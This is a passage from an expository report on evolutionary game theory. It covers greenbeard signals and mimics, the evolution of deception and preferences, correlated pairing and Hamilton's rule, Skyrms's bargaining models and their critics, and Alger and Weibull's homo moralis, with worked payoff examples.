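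A second system in the same amoeba is easier to cheat. It uses two genes, *tgrB1* and *tgrC1*, and cells cooperate when their versions match. According to *The greenbeard gene tgrB1 regulates altruism and cheating in Dictyostelium discoideum* (2024), cells with a disabled *tgrB1* cheat when mixed with normal cells. They are true mimics because they need a matching *tgrC1* signal to cheat, since a strain that lacked both genes did not. Yet none of the sequenced wild strains has these mutations, probably because the mutants make few spores when they develop only with copies of themselves.

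Gruenheit, Parkinson and colleagues (2017), in *A polychromatic ‘greenbeard' locus determines patterns of cooperation in a social amoeba*, found that natural variation in these genes predicts which strains cooperate with which, because it changes how strongly their proteins bind. This variation provides the range of tags, or colours, that cooperators in the model need, but these tags work through chemistry that a mimic has to match.

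*A gradient green-beard gene in fission yeast* (2026) reports that cells with the gene *gsf2* clump together, which protects them from stress, and that cells without the gene lower the fitness of those with it in mixed cultures. These cheats lack the label as well as the behaviour, so the finding shows that outsiders can harm a green-beard group, but not that mimics can enter one.

### Where faking brings no gain

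Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya conceded that mimics would probably destabilize any stable outcome in their model that is not a Nash equilibrium of the fitness game, such as mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. But they expected the pressure against inefficient outcomes to remain.

The coordination game from the discussion of the secret handshake shows why. A mimic who shows the mutants' sign and then plays B gets 5 from each mutant, while the mutants get 6 from one another by playing A, so the deception leaves her worse off than they are. The sign therefore stays reliable without enforcement, at least while mimics are rare among those who carry it. But it has to be new, because if B-players already use every available sign, the mutants cannot tell one another from the residents.

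### When deception takes effort

In Yuval Heller and Erik Mohlin's *Coevolution of deception and preferences*, the ability to deceive evolves alongside preferences. Each person inherits a preference over outcomes and a level of cleverness, numbered from 1 upwards. Level 1 carries no fitness penalty, and each higher level carries a larger one, either because brain tissue uses energy or because learning to deceive takes time away from learning other skills. When two people of different levels meet, the cleverer one has some chance of deceiving the other. If she succeeds, she sees his preferences and can make him expect any action she likes. He chooses his best reply to that false expectation, and she exploits his choice. If neither deceives the other, as is always the case when their levels are equal, each sees the other's preferences and they play an equilibrium.

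Stability depends on two numbers. The *deviation gain* is the most a person could add to her payoff by departing from what everyone else does. In a population of cooperators in the standing game, it is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. The *effective cost of deception* is the smallest ratio, across levels, of a level's cost to the probability that someone at that level deceives a level-1 opponent.

Heller and Mohlin's theorem covers games in which no two outcomes tie and people have some action, such as defection here, that holds an opponent below the efficient payoff. They prove that in these games everyone in a stable population plays the efficient outcome and has the lowest level of cleverness. A stable population exists only if the deviation gain is no greater than the effective cost of deception.

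In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation is therefore stable if the effective cost of deception is at least 0.1. Suppose a mutant can deceive naive cooperators a quarter of the time, at a cost of 0.03. The effective cost is 0.03 / 0.25 = 0.12, and the mutant averages 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 − 0.03 = 0.895, less than the 0.9 that the cooperators get. If the same skill cost 0.02, the effective cost would be 0.08, the mutant would average 0.905, and deceivers would spread. The threshold depends on how much the deceiver gains by exploiting a cooperator, not on the 0.9 that each victim loses. If exploiting a cooperator yielded 1.3 instead of 1, the effective cost would have to be at least 0.4.

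When the ability to deceive lowers fitness by less than that, the game has no stable population. Even a population of defectors is unstable, because the cleverest people cannot deceive one another. They see each other's preferences, so mutants at their level can use the secret handshake to upset any inefficient outcome. Heller and Mohlin conjecture an endless cycle between naive populations that cooperate and mixed ones in which people of different levels play inefficiently, much like Wiseman and Yilankaya's cycle of signs.

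Deception is extremely powerful in this model because victims believe whatever story they hear and never consider that people who tell such stories tend to cheat. Heller and Mohlin expect the same populations to be stable if deceivers were less persuasive, but leave the proof to others. A more serious restriction is that people who are not deceived see each other's preferences perfectly. A large fitness penalty for deception protects cooperation from deceivers, but if people saw these preferences with any probability below 1, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma would be unstable however large the penalty, for the same reason as in Dekel and colleagues' model.

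If preferences can depend on the opponent's type, as Herold and Kuzmics allow, everyone in some populations may stay clever enough to be hard to fool, even though this lowers their payoff. A naive mutant would avoid that loss, but residents would recognise her as an outsider and hold her payoff to 0.6. In the standing game, cooperators could therefore each give up as much as 0.3 in payoff to stay vigilant.

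The waste can be even greater in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Suppose also that being at level 2 lowers a player's payoff by 1 but guarantees a win against level 1, and that 95% of the population is at level 2. Level 2 players mostly meet each other and draw, so they average 0.05 from play and −0.95 after this deduction. Level 1 players lose 95% of their matches and also average −0.95. Neither type would gain by switching, although everyone would average 0 if the whole population were at level 1.

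### People who do not respond

Mimics exploit people who respond to signs, but other mutants may do well by not responding at all. The spiteful woman at the lake gained because the other person cut back when she fished more. Anthony DiGiovanni, Nicolas Macé and Jesse Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, object that models of this kind force him to cut back by assuming that everyone plays a best reply according to their own preferences. Their model adds people who always take the same action, whoever they face. Against someone who always fishes 4, the woman's spite no longer benefits her, just as it wouldn't if it were hidden.

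The stable weight of −1/5 fares better. Two people with that weight fish 4.17 each, and no fixed effort does better against them than 4.17. But someone who always fishes 4.17 does exactly as well as they do, so selection cannot remove her. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, in a class of symmetric games that includes this one, a population that always plays the ordinary Nash equilibrium can resist invaders, and so can one with the altruistic or spiteful preferences that earlier models predicted. Neither population can drive out every newcomer, so the theory no longer predicts altruism or spite in particular.

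Their remedy is to assume that working out a best reply slightly reduces fitness, while repeating a fixed action does not. In a single game, this eliminates both altruism and spite. The woman who always fishes 4.17 now does slightly better than the spiteful people she resembles, so her type replaces them. But once nobody adjusts to anyone else, 4.17 is too much, because the best reply to it is about 3.96. The only stable type always fishes 4.

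People play many different games, though, and someone who relies on fixed actions has to learn a separate one for each, while someone who cares about others to a certain degree can apply the same concern in all of them. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore penalize a strategy for each separate number it needs. In a setting with two games, a strategy with a different action for each incurs the penalty twice, while one with a single weight on other people's payoffs incurs it once, plus a small penalty for working out best replies.

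The simulations ran for thirty rounds with populations of ten, and every player divided their time between two versions of the fishing game. In each round almost every player switched to the best reply to a randomly chosen member of the population, and occasionally one switched at random. Typical payoffs were around 0.25, the deduction for working out best replies was 0.00001, and the deduction per number was 0.001 or 0.002 in most runs.

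With a high enough charge, concern for others returned. When one game was nearly neutral and the other had strong effects, the population became altruistic if effort in the second game helped the other player and spiteful if it hurt them. When the effects were weak in both games, the weight on others stayed near zero. When effort hurt others strongly in only about a tenth of games and helped them slightly in the rest, the population was about as spiteful as when harmful games were far more common. An even mixture of equally strong helpful and harmful games produced altruism.

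With no charge, most populations played the ordinary Nash equilibrium and had nearly the lowest total payoffs. A charge of 0.0015 moved all populations to concern for others. This gave the highest total payoffs when half the games or fewer were harmful, but nearly the lowest when nine-tenths were.

DiGiovanni and colleagues chose penalties close to the smallest that reliably produced these results, so the simulations show that some penalty is enough, but not that real brains face it. The penalty is under 1% of a typical payoff, but at least a hundred times the penalty for working out best replies. They justify the difference by arguing that a general method of choosing has to be acquired only once, while a separate habit for each situation has to be learned and then recognised as the right one every time. Their updating rule also fits learning over a lifetime better than genetic evolution.

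The same costs block the secret handshake, because a mutant who treats her own kind differently needs a more complicated strategy than the residents do. When handshakers make up 1% of the population in the coordination game, their payoff is only 0.04 higher than the residents', so a thinking cost above 0.04 stops them. Any cost stops a small enough group. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that the ordinary Nash equilibrium of a single game survives such mutants, and conjecture a similar result for many games. Inefficient populations may therefore be much more stable than either Dekel and colleagues or Heller and Mohlin concluded.

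The simulations don't include mimics, because the players see each other's preferences and fixed actions correctly. DiGiovanni and colleagues call this assumption substantive because people often have reason to misrepresent what they want. They defend it by citing results showing that players who meet repeatedly can, under certain conditions, learn each other's preferences.

### What keeps a sign informative

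In the standing game, trusting a sign gives a higher payoff than ignoring it and defecting, as long as at least two-thirds of those who show the sign are honest. If mimics lose nothing by faking it, they push the honest share below that. Trust then remains worthwhile only if the sign is inseparable from the disposition, as with the amoeba's adhesion gene, if deceivers lose more than they gain, or if new signs appear before mimics have learned the old ones.

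Human emotions are unlikely to meet the first of these conditions. *The red-beard evolutionary explanation of human sociality* raises the problem of false beards for any account of cooperation that relies on emotional markers, including Frank's. A blush and a conscience are very unlikely to depend on a single gene, so a mutation or a good actor could produce the blush without the conscience. The effort that deception requires is a more promising defence. Feigning a conscience for half an hour in front of strangers takes little effort, and strangers in the experiments could barely tell who would cooperate. Feigning one for years in front of a business partner takes more effort and risks more mistakes, although nobody has measured whether the effort exceeds the gain.

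New signs are easier to find in human life. Traulsen and Nowak mention fashions that early adopters abandon once everyone else copies them, and file-sharing networks that admit only acquaintances of existing members. When people who download without contributing get into such a network, the contributors have to start another.

A sign can also look more reliable than it is. Goodman, a researcher on human evolution at Cambridge, modelled mimics who can sometimes defect undetected, and warns that cooperation may last only because free riders have had no opportunity to defect. Until such an opportunity arises, a mimic cooperates like everyone else and gets the same 0.9, so her good record is weak evidence of what she will do when nobody can catch her.

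## Non-random pairing and fitness as a conditional expectation

A mimic gains because other people respond to the sign she shows. If people ignore signs, and cooperators meet each other more often than they would by chance, mimicry gains her nothing. Relatives who live close together are roughly in this position. In 1994 Skyrms worked out how to calculate fitness in such populations, and found that the formula was already known in decision theory.

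Write P(j | i) for the probability that an individual who plays i meets one who plays j. The average fitness of strategy i is then

f(i) = Σⱼ P(j | i) π(i, j)

where π(i, j) is the fitness from playing i against j. Under random pairing, P(j | i) is just the share of the population that plays j, so it is the same for every i. When pairing depends on type, each strategy has its own weights.

Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* uses the same sum to evaluate an act, with P(j | i) as a degree of belief. Max used it this way when he reasoned evidentially. In the evolutionary version, P is a frequency of meetings, so the formula also applies to organisms without beliefs, such as bacteria.

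Skyrms used fitness as a conditional expectation to unify the treatment of sources of correlation such as kinship, detection, signalling and limited movement within a population. He showed that selection can favour a strictly dominated strategy when pairing is correlated, and that it must favour a strictly efficient one when correlation is perfect.

### When everyone meets their own kind

A strategy i is *strictly efficient* if two players who both use it get more than two players who both use any other strategy, so that π(i, i) > π(j, j) for every other j. Suppose that individuals only ever meet their own type. The proof that i takes over has three steps:

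1. Since P(i | i) = 1, the sum for each strategy has only one term left, and f(i) = π(i, i) whatever the population looks like.
2. In the replicator equation, the growth rate of i's share minus that of j's share is f(i) − f(j), because the population average cancels out. Here it equals π(i, i) − π(j, j).
3. This difference is positive and constant, so the ratio of i-players to j-players grows exponentially for every j. As long as there were some i-players at the start, their share approaches 100%.

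The proof doesn't use dominance, because dominance depends on payoffs from mixed pairs, and no such pairs form when everyone meets their own type. In the prisoner's dilemma used throughout this report, cooperators then get 0.9 and defectors 0.6. The ratio of cooperators to defectors therefore grows exponentially at a rate of 0.3, and cooperators go from 1% to half of the population in about 15 units of time. Akin's theorem that dominated strategies die out doesn't apply, because it assumes random pairing.

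### Partial assortment in the prisoner's dilemma

Few populations sort themselves so completely. *Assortment and the evolution of cooperation in a Moran process* (2015) credits Grafen with a simple model of partial sorting, published in 1979. Each individual meets its own type with probability σ and otherwise gets a partner at random. If a share x of the population cooperates, then

- P(C | C) = σ + (1 − σ)x
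- P(C | D) = (1 − σ)x

The difference between these is σ, the index of assortativity, for every value of x. Average fitness in the standing game is

- for cooperators, 0.9σ + 0.9(1 − σ)x
- for defectors, 0.6 + 0.4(1 − σ)x

so cooperators are ahead when 0.9σ − 0.6 + 0.5(1 − σ)x is positive.

When cooperators are rare, x is close to 0 and they can invade only if 0.9σ > 0.6, or σ > 2/3. When nearly everyone cooperates, x is close to 1 and cooperators can resist defectors if 0.4σ > 0.1, or σ > 1/4. Keeping defectors out is easier because a defector gets only 0.1 more from exploiting a cooperator than cooperators get from each other, and 0.3 less when he meets another defector. A rare cooperator, by contrast, gets nothing unless she meets another cooperator.

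Between 1/4 and 2/3, the outcome depends on how many cooperators there are at the start.

| Index of assortativity (σ) | Share of cooperators above which they take over |
|---|---|
| 1/4 or less | none is enough |
| 0.3 | 94% |
| 0.4 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.6 | 30% |
| 2/3 or more | any share |

If everyone played this game with a full sibling, σ would be about 1/2 for a newly arisen trait. That is enough to maintain cooperation once it is common, but too little for it to spread when it is rare.

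*Assortment and Reciprocity Mechanisms for Promotion of Cooperation* (2019) finds the same sequence in a class of prisoner's dilemmas. As assortment rises, defection first takes over from any starting mix, then either behaviour can persist, and finally cooperation takes over. With other payoffs the middle stage can differ; if exploiting a cooperator yielded 1.6 instead of 1, cooperators could still invade when σ exceeded 2/3, but could drive defectors out only when it exceeded 0.7. Between those values, each type could invade the other, so the two would coexist.

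### Two chances to find a partner

A constant σ makes the algebra easy, but the way people find partners may produce a σ that changes with the population. Skyrms gave an example in which cooperators get a second chance:

1. Everyone pairs up at random. If two cooperators meet, they recognise each other and play.
2. Everyone else goes back into the pool, pairs up at random again, and plays with whoever turns up.

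Cooperators who play in the first round make up x² of the population. This leaves x(1 − x) cooperators and 1 − x defectors in the pool, so the share of cooperators there is x/(1 + x). That is the probability that a defector ends up with a cooperator. A cooperator finds another in the first round with probability x, and otherwise has the same chance as a defector in the second. Her total probability is

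x + (1 − x) · x/(1 + x) = 2x/(1 + x)

Cooperators therefore average 1.8x/(1 + x), and defectors average (x + 0.6)/(1 + x). Cooperators do better when 1.8x > x + 0.6, so they must make up more than 75% of the population. At 50%, they get 0.6 and defectors get 0.73, so cooperation dies out even though cooperators recognise each other perfectly and never play a defector in the first round.

The index of assortativity here is x/(1 + x). It approaches 1/2 when cooperators are common but falls to zero as they become rare, because a second random draw is then as unlikely as the first to find a cooperator. More searching lowers the threshold. With k rounds of searching before the final pairing, cooperators need a share above 0.6/(0.5 + 0.3k), which is 30% for five rounds and 17% for ten. The threshold stays above zero for any finite number of rounds, even though searching doesn't reduce payoffs in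 this model. Frank's cooperators, who lose some payoff each time they investigate a stranger, face the same difficulty when they are rare.

### Hamilton's rule

In the standing game, the advantage of cooperators depends on how common they are. In a *donation game* it does not. A cooperator gives up c to provide her partner with b, and a defector gives nothing. Average fitness is

- for cooperators, P(C | C)b − c
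- for defectors, P(C | D)b

Subtracting the second from the first gives [P(C | C) − P(C | D)]b − c. The expression in brackets is σ, so cooperators spread when

σb > c

This is *Hamilton's rule*, which the biologist William Hamilton introduced in 1964 to explain why animals help their relatives. In his version, relatedness takes the place of σ. *Non-vertical cultural transmission, assortment and the evolution of cooperation* defines relatedness as the probability that a gene sampled from the helper is identical by descent to one at the same position in the recipient. Relatedness between full siblings is 1/2, so help between them spreads if the recipient gains more than twice what the helper gives up.

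The derivation uses only the difference, σ, between a cooperator's and a defector's probability of meeting a cooperator, so it does not require kinship. Researchers can estimate σ from data. *Eco-Evolutionary Feedback and the Invasion of Cooperation in Prisoner's Dilemma Games* shows that if cooperators are scored as 1 and defectors as 0, σ equals the covariance between an individual's score and the partner's score, divided by the variance of the scores.

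If σ is constant, the rule doesn't depend on x, so the initial share of helpers doesn't affect whether help spreads or dies out. That share does matter when σ varies with x. For example, with Skyrms's two chances to find a partner, and help that gives the recipient three times what the helper loses, x/(1 + x) has to exceed 1/3, so helpers spread only if they already make up more than half of the population.

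The standing game doesn't fit the simple rule because it has no single b and c. Someone who cooperates with a defector gives up 0.6 and adds 0.4 to the defector's payoff. Someone who cooperates with a cooperator gives up 0.1 and adds 0.9 to the other's payoff. *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?* defines b and c as the effects of a lone cooperator among defectors, then compares the rule with the true condition for selection. The two always agree if each further cooperator raises a fellow cooperator's payoff by as much as the first one raised the defectors' payoffs. Here those amounts are 0.9 and 0.4, so the condition isn't met. With b = 0.4 and c = 0.6, the rule implies that cooperation can't spread even at σ = 1, but it does spread when σ is above 2/3.

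Adding a third parameter corrects this. *The causal meaning of Hamilton's rule* uses a game in which two paired cooperators each receive an extra synergy payoff d. Rare cooperators spread if σ(b + d) > c, and common ones resist defectors if σb > c − d. In the standing game, b = 0.4, c = 0.6 and d = 0.5, which gives the same thresholds for σ as before, 2/3 and 1/4.

### A test of stability for correlated populations

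The usual definition of an evolutionarily stable strategy assumes that rare mutants nearly always meet residents. If σ is 0.8, a rare mutant mostly meets other mutants, so its payoff against its own type matters from the start. In the standing game, cooperators then invade a population of defectors and resist invasion by defectors, the reverse of what the usual definition implies.

Skyrms took his replacement from decision theory. Jeffrey called a decision *ratifiable* if the chosen act still has the highest expected value given that the agent has decided on it. The evolutionary counterpart of having decided is a population in which nearly everyone plays the strategy. A strategy is *adaptively ratifiable* if it has above-average fitness in every mixed population close enough to one where everyone plays it.

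The definition refers to nearby populations because the fitness of an absent strategy is undefined. For example, the probability that a defector meets a cooperator is defined only when there are some defectors. If a few are present and the residents' strategy is adaptively ratifiable, its share grows under the replicator equation until the defectors are gone. Under random pairing, a strategy is adaptively ratifiable exactly when it is an ESS.

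With constant assortment, cooperation in the standing game is adaptively ratifiable when σ is above 1/4 and defection is adaptively ratifiable when σ is below 2/3, so both are when σ is between those values. Both are also adaptively ratifiable when cooperators have two chances to find a partner, because cooperators have higher fitness when they make up more than 75% of the population and defectors have higher fitness when cooperators make up less. Adaptive ratifiability therefore identifies which populations can recover from a small disturbance, but not which of them will arise.

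### Why a shared signal doesn't produce cooperation

Game theorists had studied correlation before Skyrms did. In 1974 Robert Aumann introduced the *correlated equilibrium*, in which a random device privately recommends an action to each player, and these recommendations may be correlated. They form an equilibrium if no player can gain by departing from a recommendation, given what it reveals about the others' recommendations and assuming the others follow theirs.

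Such a device would help the two people at the doorway. A coin toss can decide who goes ahead and gets 3, and who waits and gets 1. Neither would gain by ignoring the result, and each gets 2 on average. If they chose independently and played the only symmetric equilibrium, each going ahead three-quarters of the time, they would average 0.75.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the device cannot produce cooperation. Suppose it always gives both players the same recommendation, and one of them receives "cooperate". She knows that her partner received the same recommendation and will follow it. She gets 0.9 if she obeys and 1 if she defects, so she defects. In a correlated equilibrium, the device never recommends a strictly dominated action, because the player could always do better by switching.

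The recommendations can be as strongly correlated as the types in Skyrms's model, but Aumann's player uses the same probabilities for her partner's action whether she obeys or not, as a causal decision theorist would. In Skyrms's population, cooperators and defectors meet different partners, so when correlation is perfect, cooperators have a fitness of 0.9 and defectors 0.6.

### When unlike types meet

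Correlation can also be negative. In *Evolution and the Social Contract*, Skyrms (2007) illustrates this with a game he calls the Prisoner's Delight, in which cooperating is best whatever the other player does.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 1 |
| **Defect** | 2 | 0 |

Under random pairing, cooperators take over and everyone gets 3. But if each individual always meets the opposite type, a defector gets 2 and a cooperator gets 1. Defecting lowers the defector's payoff by 1 and the partner's by 2, so Skyrms classifies it as spite.

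Everyone can meet the opposite type only when the two types are equally common. Suppose that individuals pair with the opposite type as far as numbers allow, and that those left over pair with their own. When cooperators are a minority, they all meet defectors and get 1. Defectors get 2 if they meet a cooperator and 0 otherwise, an average of 2x/(1 − x), where x is the share of cooperators. This average equals 1 when x is 1/3, so a population that starts half and half settles at one-third cooperators, with both types averaging 1. The most efficient outcome is for everyone to cooperate and get 3, but the population reaches it only if it starts with more than two-thirds cooperators. Negative correlation can therefore favour types that harm others more than themselves, whereas positive correlation favours types that do well with their own kind.

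Skyrms gives a real example from *E. coli*. One strain produces a poison that kills other strains but not its own, though making the poison slows the strain's reproduction. In a well-stirred beaker, a few poisoners do too little damage to make up for their slower reproduction. But in a petri dish, where bacteria interact mainly with their neighbours, a clump of poisoners can take over.

### Does the explanation assume the correlation it needs?

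In all these models, the outcome depends on how individuals are paired, so an explanation of real behaviour needs good reasons for the kind of pairing it assumes. In *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice*, D'Arms, Batterman and Górny (1998) raised this point against Skyrms's account of why people divide things equally.

In his model, two players each demand a share of a cake. Modest players demand 1/3, fair players 1/2 and greedy players 2/3. Both get what they demand if the demands total no more than the whole cake, and otherwise both get nothing. With random pairing, a population can end up all fair, or half modest and half greedy. In the mixed outcome everyone averages 1/3 of a cake, and a rare fair player would average only 1/4, because half her partners are greedy.

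Skyrms then assumed that every type meets its own kind more often than by chance, using the same formula as above with σ = 0.2. The mixed outcome now has five modest players for every three greedy ones. A rare fair player meets her own kind 20% of the time and a modest player 50% of the time, so she averages 0.35, more than the 1/3 the others get. Fair division takes over from any starting point that includes all three types.

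D'Arms and colleagues asked why anyone should expect positive correlation in particular. Skyrms had suggested that individuals with the same strategy tend to meet because populations don't disperse much. That makes sense for inherited traits, but he gave no evidence that bargaining strategies are inherited, and he wanted his account to cover cultural change too. Some positive correlation is plausible if children learn a strategy from their parents and then deal mostly with people who grew up with them. Positive correlation is harder to justify when people choose strategies by working out which will benefit them most.

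If people can influence whom they meet, only fair players have a reason to seek out their own kind. Modest players get 1/3 from everyone. Greedy players get nothing from each other, so they should avoid each other. In simulations by D'Arms and colleagues, the modest-greedy outcome returned when only fair players sought out their own kind, again with a strength of 0.2. When greedy players also avoided one another, with the same strength, about 67% more of the possible starting points led to that outcome. Lowering the payoffs of choosy players added roughly another 13%, because modest players don't need to search.

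In *Stability and Explanatory Significance of Some Simple Evolutionary Models*, Skyrms (2000) replied that his correlated bargaining model is *structurally stable*, meaning that any sufficiently small change to its equations preserves the overall pattern of outcomes. He also proved that fair division still takes over under any rule, not just the replicator equation, that makes strategies with above-average fitness more common and those with below-average fitness less common.

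This answers a worry about small errors in the model, but D'Arms and colleagues had proposed a large change, from greedy players who meet each other too often to greedy players who avoid each other. Even small errors are harmless only up to a point, because a rare fair player averages 1/4 + σ/2 by the formula above, so the modest-greedy outcome is stable again once σ falls below 1/6. Skyrms agreed that changes in the pattern of correlation can alter the result. He described his models as the beginning of an explanation and said that completing it would require independent arguments for the correlation he had assumed.

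Barrett, Eells and colleagues (1999), in *Models and Reality*, wanted evidence as well as arguments, and thought it should be possible to test whether children resemble their parents in how they bargain. They doubted that early humans were often in situations where they had to make simultaneous demands and lost everything if they asked for too much. They also suspected that the modest-greedy outcome would be more likely if people chose partners for their own advantage.

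The prisoner's dilemma supports Skyrms's argument better than the cake game does. If two people play only when both agree to, and they can tell cooperators from defectors, cooperators reject defectors, who are left to play each other. Self-interested partner choice then produces positive correlation, whereas in the cake game it leads greedy players to seek out modest ones, who have no reason to refuse. Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma also cannot evolve without correlation. Skyrms concludes in the 2007 lecture that kin selection, group selection, repeated play and every other successful explanation work by making cooperation more likely to be met with cooperation. On this view, the models do not establish which mechanism produced the correlation or whether it was strong enough.

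Later work has derived the correlation instead of assuming it. *Mobility can promote the evolution of cooperation via emergent self-assortment dynamics* models individuals that move and form groups, and measures how strongly cooperators end up grouped together. Cooperators became more common when this assortment, multiplied by b, exceeded c, as Hamilton's rule predicts.

Repeated play can produce correlation even when partners meet at random. In Skyrms's example, a player scores 3 in a round of mutual cooperation, 2 in a round of mutual defection, 4 for exploiting a cooperator and 1 for being exploited. After each round there is a 60% chance of another. Some players use tit for tat, cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move, while others always defect. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate throughout and average 7.5 each. Against a constant defector, a tit-for-tat player is exploited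 only in the first round and averages 4, while the defector averages 7. Two defectors average 5 each. Tit for tat therefore spreads if more than two-thirds of the population already use it, and otherwise dies out.

The threshold means that repeated play can explain how cooperation lasts but not how it begins. Skyrms notes that the same is true of a model of group selection in which field mice breed for several generations in separate haystacks before mixing again. He discusses several ways a few cooperators could get started, including the secret handshake and imitation among neighbours, but he applies them to games in which cooperating is the best response to a cooperator. In such games the correlation can fade once cooperation is established, but in the standing prisoner's dilemma it has to last, because defectors can invade again if σ falls below 1/4.

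## Private preferences among players who tend to meet their own kind

Skyrms's cooperators and defectors always take the same action, whereas people who act on preferences may change what they do when the population changes. If nobody can see those preferences and pairing is random, selection favours behaviour that maximises fitness. Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo moralis*, kept preferences hidden but let people meet their own type more often than they would by chance. They found that selection then favours a mixture of self-interest and a kind of morality, with more weight on morality when pairing is more assortative.

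### Bergstrom's algebra

Alger and Weibull (2012), in *Homo Moralis*, an earlier version of the same paper, describe pairing with a method that the economist Theodore Bergstrom published in 2003. Let ε be the mutants' share of the population, and let φ be the probability that a resident meets a resident minus the probability that a mutant meets a resident. Each mixed match contains one resident and one mutant, so as many residents meet mutants as mutants meet residents. Given this balance, φ and ε determine all the probabilities:

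- a resident meets a resident with probability φ + (1 − φ)(1 − ε)
- a mutant meets a resident with probability (1 − φ)(1 − ε)

The index of assortativity, σ, is the value that φ approaches as the mutants' share of the population approaches zero. Residents then almost always meet other residents, while a mutant meets another mutant with probability σ. For example, if φ is 1/2 and mutants are 1% of the population, a mutant meets another mutant 50.5% of the time, and a resident meets a mutant 0.5% of the time.

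Grafen's model of partial sorting is the special case in which φ stays the same whatever the mix of types. In Skyrms's example with two chances to find a partner, the limit of φ depends on which type is rare. Alger and Weibull's result doesn't cover that example, because it requires σ to be the same whichever type is the mutant.

### Why a mutant has nothing to gain

A *homo moralis* is a person who chooses x to maximise

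u(x, y) = (1 − κ)π(x, y) + κπ(x, x)

Here π(x, y) is her fitness given what the other player does, and π(x, x) is what it would be if the other player did the same as she does. The weight κ, her degree of morality, lies between 0 and 1. At κ = 0 she maximises her fitness, and at κ = 1 she does whatever would be best if everybody did it, which Alger and Weibull compare to Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative. Alger recalls that the formula came out of the mathematics and that they named it afterwards. They had not set out to study Kantian morality.

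Their theorem is that homo moralis is stable when κ equals σ. To see why, suppose everyone plays x and a rare mutant plays z. She meets a resident with probability 1 − σ and another mutant with probability σ, so her expected fitness is

(1 − σ)π(z, x) + σπ(z, z)

This is exactly what a resident with κ = σ maximises when she expects her partner to play x. She plays x because no other action gives a higher value. If the mutant also plays x, her fitness is π(x, x), the same as the residents'. If she plays anything that a resident would not be willing to play, her fitness is lower.

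The theorem requires three things:

- The possible actions form a closed, bounded range without gaps, and small changes in actions have small effects on fitness and on what people want. In a game with only a few actions, the probabilities of choosing them provide the range.
- Players know how common each type is, though not whom they are facing, and they play an equilibrium.
- The mutant's preference differs from the residents' in a way that affects behaviour.

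Alger and Weibull also prove a partial converse. If a population with some other preference always settles on one action, and homo moralis with κ = σ would not settle on it, then mutants committed to a better action can invade. Purely selfish people are therefore usually vulnerable when σ is above zero and each person's action affects the other's fitness. If other people's actions don't affect one's own fitness, every degree of morality does equally well.

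In the standing prisoner's dilemma, a homo moralis player values cooperating with a cooperator at 0.9 and defecting against one at (1 − κ) + 0.6κ, so she cooperates if κ is above 1/4. She values cooperating with a defector at 0.9κ and defecting against one at 0.6, so she cooperates if κ is above 2/3. The same thresholds apply to σ for fixed cooperators, who could resist defectors above 1/4 and invade them above 2/3. When κ is between 1/4 and 2/3, a population of homo moralis can settle on either cooperation or defection. The theorem identifies a preference without determining which of these outcomes will occur.

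Other prisoner's dilemmas have a single outcome for each κ. Alger and Weibull use one in which exploiting a cooperator yields 7, mutual cooperation 5, mutual defection 3 and being exploited 2. The thresholds happen to be 1/4 and 2/3 again, but between them everyone's probability of cooperating rises smoothly with κ. At κ = 1/2, each player cooperates two-thirds of the time.

Selection acting directly on strategies would lead to the same behaviour whenever homo moralis has only one best reply. The theorem therefore does not show that organisms with σ above zero must have moral preferences, since a fixed habit that produced the same behaviour would do equally well. Alger thinks the advantage of preferences is that they let someone work out what to do in new situations, which a habit alone does not.

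### Restraint at the lake

In the fishing game, effort x against effort y gives fitness (10 − y/2)x − x². If everyone is a homo moralis with κ = σ, each person's effort is

x = 10 / [2 + (1 + σ)/2]

People fish less as σ rises, and because fitness-maximisers overfish, everybody is better off.

| | Effort | Fitness |
|---|---|---|
| **Hidden preferences, σ = 0** | 4 | 16 |
| **Hidden preferences, σ = 1/4** | 3.81 | 16.33 |
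| **Hidden preferences, σ = 1/2** | 3.64 | 16.53 |
| **Hidden preferences, σ = 1** | 3.33 | 16.67 |
| **Visible preferences, random pairing** | 4.17 | 15.6 |

Suppose σ is 1/2 and the residents are fitness-maximisers who fish 4 and get 16 each. A mutant who fishes 3.6 gets 15.84 against a resident and 16.56 against another mutant. She averages 16.20, so her type spreads. Once everyone fishes 3.64 and gets 16.53, a mutant who goes back to fishing 4 averages only 16.36 and one who fishes 3.33 averages only 16.41, so neither can invade.

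Visible spite benefited the spiteful person because the other person responded by fishing less. When preferences are hidden, nobody responds to a mutant's preference, so she gains only from what other mutants do when they meet her. Greed hurts her in those meetings because her partner is equally greedy.

Between siblings, both effects operate at once. According to Alger, if preferences are visible and pairing is assortative, the stable weight on the other person's fitness is below σ when the players' actions are substitutes and above σ when they are complements. For two siblings at the lake, with σ = 1/2, the stable weight is about 0.23, compared with −0.20 for strangers. For siblings in the team example, where each one's effort makes the other's more worthwhile, it is about 0.77. Alger suggests that generosity within families may vary between regions for this reason, since whale hunting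 depends on teamwork, whereas in farming one relative's effort may make another's less necessary. This remains a conjecture, because the regions differed in many ways besides how people made a living.

### Why this morality is not altruism

At the lake, a population of altruists who put a weight of 1/2 on the other player's fitness fishes as much as a population of homo moralis with κ = 1/2. The two preferences lead to different behavior in the prisoner's dilemma.

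An altruist with weight α cooperates with a cooperator if 0.9 + 0.9α is more than 1, which holds for any α above 1/9. If she cooperates with a defector, she gives up 0.6 to add 0.4 to the defector's payoff, which she would do only if she cared at least one and a half times as much about the defector as about herself.

Altruists with α = σ can be displaced by defectors at one value of σ and by cooperators at another. When σ is 0.2, altruists with α = 0.2 can cooperate with one another, but a rare defector among them averages 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92, more than their 0.9, so defectors spread. A homo moralis with κ = 0.2 defects, so rare defectors do no better than she does. When σ is 0.8, altruists with α = 0.8 who have settled into mutual defection stay there, because none of them wants to cooperate with a defector. Rare cooperators average 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, more than the altruists' 0.6,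 and take over. A homo moralis with κ = 0.8 cooperates whatever she expects from her partner.

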